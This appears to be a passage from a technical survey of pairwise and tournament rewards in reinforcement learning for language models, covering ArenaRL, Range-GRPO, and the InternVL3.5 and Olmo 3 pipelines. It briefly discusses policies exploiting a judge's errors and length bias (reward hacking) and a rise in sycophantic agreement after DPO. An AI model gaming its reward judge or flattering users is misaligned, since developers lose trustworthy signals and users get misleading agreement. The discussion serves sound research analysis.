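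| Knockout in which two defeats eliminate an answer | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Compare all pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing all pairs, with half the comparisons. It first compares seven sampled answers with an eighth that the policy writes by always choosing the most probable next token. The results determine the seeding, which keeps strong answers from eliminating each other early. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, so the advantages again don't reflect how much better one answer is than another. *ArenaFlow* (2026) later used the same tournament for its ranking step.

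In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached 41.8% on travel planning, compared with 16.4% for GRPO and 17.2% for GSPO with separate scores. But ArenaRL's judge also read each attempt's reasoning and use of tools, while the baselines' judge read only the final answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise judging.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the judge and training data the same and changed only how they turned judgements into rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, with eight per prompt. The model scored 32.1 before training. In their simplest tournament, a report earns a point for each match it wins, and they run the knockout several times.

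| Reward | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Scores on separate criteria, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Scores on separate criteria, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rates over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three knockouts | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 46.3 | 55.0 |

(An epoch is one pass over the training data, and GDPO is a variant of GRPO for several rewards.)

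Win rates over all pairs clearly beat ordinary GRPO scoring, but GDPO caught up by the end of the second epoch. Good results in open-ended writing therefore don't always require pairwise judgements. The ranking of the tournaments is unreliable because each result comes from a single training run, and using three knockouts and using four swapped places between epochs. Three knockouts need 21 judge calls per prompt instead of 28 and cut training time from 89 hours to 68, although training with separate scores took only about 11 hours.

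### Random pairs and a reward for variety

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons further. Its method, PPR-GDE, randomly splits eight answers into four pairs and judges each pair in both orders. That takes 8 judge calls, compared with 56 for all pairs in both orders. If the two verdicts on a pair disagree, the method drops both answers. Otherwise, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one.

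Chance now affects the rewards, since the second-best answer loses if it is paired with the best. In the group of four above, that happens a third of the time, so the second-best answer's average result is +1/3. The averages for all four are +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1, in the same proportions as the advantages from all six comparisons. Before the method adjusts the rewards, random pairing therefore gives the same update on average, but with more noise.

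One adjustment discourages long answers by multiplying each winning answer's reward by the shortest winner's length divided by that answer's own length. Another adds a bonus for answers that differ in meaning from others in the group, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on role-play, in which a model answers as a given character. Their baselines were PPO and GRPO with scores from 0 to 5. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. An automatic judge rated style and general answer quality from 0 to 5, and the last column gives the number of groups of answers with similar meanings.

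| Training | Character's style | General answer quality | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| PPO | 4.71 | 2.74 | 1.54 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| PPR-GDE without the variety bonus | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

Compared with GRPO, pairwise rewards alone improved style and general quality but slightly reduced variety. Adding the bonus restored some variety but lowered general quality, which stayed below the untrained model's. On a smaller Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, PPR-GDE again had the best style score, but its general quality score was 2.25, compared with 2.99 for GRPO. The style scores are too close to the maximum of 5 to distinguish the trained models clearly.

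### Comparing ranges instead of scores

Win rates deal with unreliable scores by ignoring their size. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, published in October 2026, keep the size but give less weight to uncertain comparisons. Their judge's assessment of each answer becomes a range of plausible rewards, with the width set by the errors on a small labelled dataset. If a range has midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$, the advantage is

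$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

The wider the range, the less a comparison contributes, and $\lambda$ controls how strong this effect is. If every range narrows to a single point, the formula gives Dr. GRPO's advantage, so it does not amplify small differences.

Because the weights apply to pairs, they can change an advantage's sign. In one group from the training logs, a wrong answer had a range of 0 to 0.12, six correct answers had ranges of 0.71 to 1, and another correct answer had a range of 0.48 to 1. If only the midpoints are used, that last answer falls just below the group mean and gets an advantage of −0.002. With $\lambda=1$, Range-GRPO gives it about +0.003, which has the right sign, but the change is negligible next to the wrong answer's advantage of about −0.56.

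Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics problems with known answers and 1,024 questions from other subjects without known answers. They compared Range-GRPO with TraPO and UARM. TraPO selects unlabelled questions on which training progresses as it does on labelled ones. UARM scales each answer's advantage by that answer's uncertainty.

| Method | Mathematics average | Average on other subjects |
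|---|---|---|
| UARM | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| TraPO | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7 | 56.6 |
| Training with all answers known | 41.9 | 57.8 |

These methods differ in more than how they compare answers. A small artificial task tests the pairwise weights more closely, because every method in it built its ranges the same way. Range-GRPO chose the best option 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Dr. GRPO using midpoints. With three runs each and standard deviations of 7.7 and 14.1 points, that gap could easily be due to chance.

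### No margin, and a judge that makes mistakes

When comparisons go into the reward, the loss has no margin, so no fixed margin has to be fitted to fresh answers. As in ordinary GRPO, the advantages don't depend on how strongly the policy already prefers an answer, and clipping is still needed to limit the update. Developers who want updates to weaken as the policy more strongly favors the preferred answer over the rejected one would have to add a pairwise term to the loss, as Yari and Koto did.

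Win rates also don't show progress, because without ties their average over a group is always 0.5, however good the answers become. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on separate evaluations to see whether training was working.

The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors, as it did with the proxy in the DeepMind experiment. Random errors do limited harm. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. On average, such reversals would change win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 to 0.90, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.10, which keeps the images in the same order.

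Consistent errors are more dangerous because they don't average out. A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers consistently, so removing circular judgements won't reveal its bias. Cao and colleagues adjust for length, but their example answers from PPR-GDE are many times longer than GRPO's, which may mean their judge still favoured length.

Evaluating a model with the same judge used in training can miss this kind of exploitation. Yang and colleagues used the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge reports during training and in their main evaluation, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's preferences. The evidence for Pref-GRPO is stronger because it also scored higher than the baselines on three image-quality measures that no training run had used as a reward.

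## InternVL3.5 and Olmo 3: pairwise training first, online training second

Developers can train with the two kinds of loss in sequence rather than bring comparisons into online training. They first use a pairwise loss on stored pairs, then GRPO or GSPO on fresh answers, leaving both losses unchanged. Only the model's weights carry over from the first stage to the second. Two technical reports from 2025 describe this approach in detail and compare the full sequence with its parts.

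### Cascade RL in InternVL3.5

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models from Shanghai AI Laboratory that accept images and text and have 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models go through a two-stage process called cascade reinforcement learning (Cascade RL).

The offline stage uses mixed preference optimisation (MPO), a weighted sum of three losses:

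$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

Unlike the DPO loss, the BCO (binary classifier optimisation) loss scores each answer separately and trains the policy to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The last term is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the chosen answer, like SLIME's anchor.

The online stage uses GSPO without a reference model. Its questions come partly from the offline data, which contains about 200,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the questions whose stored answers had an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8, then added questions from newer datasets, for a total of about 70,000. The filter helps avoid uniform groups, since even at a pass rate of 0.8 only 17% of groups of eight would be uniform. But the accuracies come from the stored answers, so they may be out of date for a policy just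 trained with MPO.

To compare the stages, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and averaged its scores on seven math and reasoning benchmarks, most of which include images.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one episode | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two episodes | 11,000 | 58.2 |
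| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 |

Running MPO for 300 GPU hours before GSPO raised the final score by 3.0 points, while running GSPO for another 5,500 GPU hours raised it by only 0.9. GSPO added 4.0 points after MPO and 3.7 without it, so the gains from the two stages are nearly additive.

The 300 hours probably leave out the time spent generating the stored answers, which several models can share. MPO also gave the model extra training data. The comparison has no run with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, and none with the stages reversed. The sequence works well, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the pairwise loss from those of the data and the order.

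Both stages raised the average score at all eight model sizes. MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and GSPO added 2.9 to 9.6. The largest model scored 60.4 after fine-tuning, 62.4 after MPO and 66.9 after GSPO.

### Why the offline stage comes first

Wang and colleagues argue that online training can improve a model more than offline training can, but takes much more compute. They therefore use offline training as a warm-up, so that the online stage learns from better answers. They also observe that stronger models train more stably online.

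A warm-up can also produce more groups that mix correct and incorrect responses. If MPO raised the pass rate on a hard question from 0.05 to 0.1, the chance that a group of eight is mixed would rise from 34% to 57%, and the online stage would waste fewer samples on that question.

They also argue that offline training reduces reward hacking, because the policy doesn't generate the answers it trains on and so can't search for ones that exploit a faulty reward. Over-optimisation is still possible, as in the offline arm of the DeepMind experiment.

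The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) gives a related reason for adding an online stage. Preference optimisation mainly changes the ranking of behaviours that fine-tuning has already made available. Developers who stop there may over-optimise a narrow style and leave errors that appear only when the model generates its own answers.

### Olmo 3's pairs from a strong and a weak model

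*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both have 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions and go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and online reinforcement learning.

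The DPO stage for the Think models uses 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B writes the chosen answer to each prompt and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one. Nobody judges the individual pairs. The method, called delta learning, assumes that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either one.

An experiment on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model supports this assumption. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

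| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 |
| More fine-tuning, on the chosen answers only | 64.5 |
| DPO on the chosen and rejected answers | 72.9 |

Imitating the chosen answers made the model worse on every benchmark, although Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were weaker than the data the model had already seen. The same answers became useful when DPO contrasted them with worse ones, so the benefit of DPO here did not come simply from more good examples. The InternVL3.5 comparison lacks this control, in which a model trains on the chosen answers alone.

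The result seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where a large difference in quality did not help unless the starting policy might have written one of the answers. One possible explanation is that Qwen3 32B's answers were close to what Olmo would write, because Olmo's fine-tuning data already included many reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model.

For the Instruct models, the researchers added pairs selected by a GPT judge. The first version of these pairs did not improve on an older dataset, probably because most candidate answers came from strong models and differed too little. Scores rose when the researchers always included answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

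### Olmo 3's online stage

The online stage, OlmoRL, is a version of GRPO that adopts several changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. It weights all tokens equally, raises the upper clipping limit, and omits the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. It also uses a more efficient form of DAPO's dynamic sampling.

To correct for the mismatch between generation and training software, OlmoRL multiplies each token's term by

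$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{generate}}(y_t)},\ \rho\right)$$

where both probabilities come from the same weights and $\rho$ is a cap that keeps a single token from dominating the update. Programs check the answers to mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks, and a language model scores chat answers from 0 to 1.

Generating answers took most of the computation in online training, about 14 times as much as the updates for the 7-billion-parameter Think model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full set of DPO runs with different learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

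### Whether DPO helps the online stage

Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, starting once from the fine-tuned model and once from the DPO model. The table again gives averages over ten benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

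The DPO model led the fine-tuned model by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 points after it. Reinforcement learning added 1.4 points to the DPO model and 1.8 to the fine-tuned model, so DPO didn't make the online stage more effective. The online stage mostly preserved the lead that DPO had produced, much as in InternVL3.5.

Each result comes from one run, and about a third of the final lead comes from GPQA, a science benchmark that the researchers classify as noisy. The DPO model still finished ahead on eight of the ten benchmarks.

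The lead lasted longest on tasks that the online stage did not improve, such as AlpacaEval. On OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark whose training problems were part of the online data, both models ended at about the same level. Developers who care only about tasks with a reliable online reward may therefore gain little from DPO.

With up to 32 attempts per problem, the DPO model solved more AIME problems than the fine-tuned model, even though DPO had lowered its entropy. Lower entropy might have made it a worse starting point for reinforcement learning, but the AIME result matters because reinforcement learning often works by making a model more reliably give the right answers it already finds occasionally.

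The model that scores best after DPO isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. For the chat and multi-turn pairs of the Instruct models, the team kept the chosen and rejected answers within 100 tokens of each other in length. This made the models' answers shorter and lowered their mathematics scores, yet the 7-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning than it did without the length control. The online stage limited that model's answers to about 8,000 tokens, and the researchers suggest that a more concise model made better use of those tokens. Reinforcement learning also tended to become unstable earlier when it started from the higher-scoring model trained without length control.

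### What the sequence avoids

Running DPO before GSPO avoids two problems with adding a DPO term to the GSPO loss. The combined loss measures change from two different starting points, and its DPO term keeps updating the model on answers that GSPO has already clipped. When the stages are separate, DPO's reference model is no longer needed after the offline stage, and neither InternVL3.5 nor Olmo 3 uses a reference model online. GSPO or GRPO then applies its own clipping to every online update.

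Developers also don't have to form pairs at every step or find a common scale for the two losses. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model with separate settings for each stage. DPO used batches of 32 and a declining learning rate. GRPO used groups of eight, a constant learning rate, and clipping limits of 0.2 below and 0.272 above.

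### What a later stage can undo

Once training moves from the pairwise loss to the online loss, nothing in the online loss preserves the margins that the pairwise loss created. The scores of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model on IFEval and IFBench, which test how precisely a model follows instructions, show what can happen.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | 750 online steps | 2,300 online steps |
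|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but the longer online run removed the whole gain, even though its training included chat answers. DPO lowered the IFEval score, and the online stage then raised it above its pre-DPO level. The 7-billion-parameter Think model kept its AlpacaEval gain, so the loss isn't inevitable, but developers can easily miss it if they look only at average scores.

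InternVL3.5 shows a milder version of the same problem. On LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning with images, five of the eight models scored lower after GSPO than after MPO. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 after fine-tuning, 59.7 after MPO and 55.7 after GSPO.

A later stage may also fail to correct a fault from an earlier one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Pairs from the strong and weak Qwen models raised the rate more than the GPT-judged pairs did. Rewards for correct mathematics or working code do little to discourage sycophancy.

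### Pairs that go stale

Stored pairs go stale as DPO changes the policy. Song describes methods that reduce this problem by giving less weight to answers that the current policy is unlikely to generate. Ettinger and colleagues instead varied the number of pairs and chose the best checkpoint. In their tests, scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving. Staleness could explain the plateaus, but so could ordinary over-optimisation.

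Semi-online DPO would be an intermediate option, but it would give up part of the saving that makes the offline stage attractive, because it needs pairs from the model being trained, and these have to be generated separately for each model in a family. Pairs written by other models can be reused across the whole family.

### Pipelines in 2026

According to the guide *What Broke & Why*, developers training for reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable rewards often skip the pairwise stage and go straight from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning, because preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly. In Olmo 3, however, DPO did improve correctness, raising the 7-billion-parameter Think model's scores from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025 and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. But Olmo 3's pairs contrasted good and bad reasoning, whereas preference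 data usually reflects what people or judges like.

*Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026, also puts pairwise training before online training, but interrupts the online stage. Its small model first learns from a larger teacher model, then trains for one pass with offline DPO, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The loss averages the implicit reward over an answer's tokens and uses $\beta = 5$, which for 100-token answers is equivalent to $\beta = 0.05$ in ordinary DPO.

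The reinforcement learning that followed eventually became unstable, which the report attributes to high learning rates and old answers. The developers therefore alternated reinforcement learning with short periods of supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added new abilities but could weaken what the model had learned online, so they averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning and continued reinforcement learning from the averaged weights.
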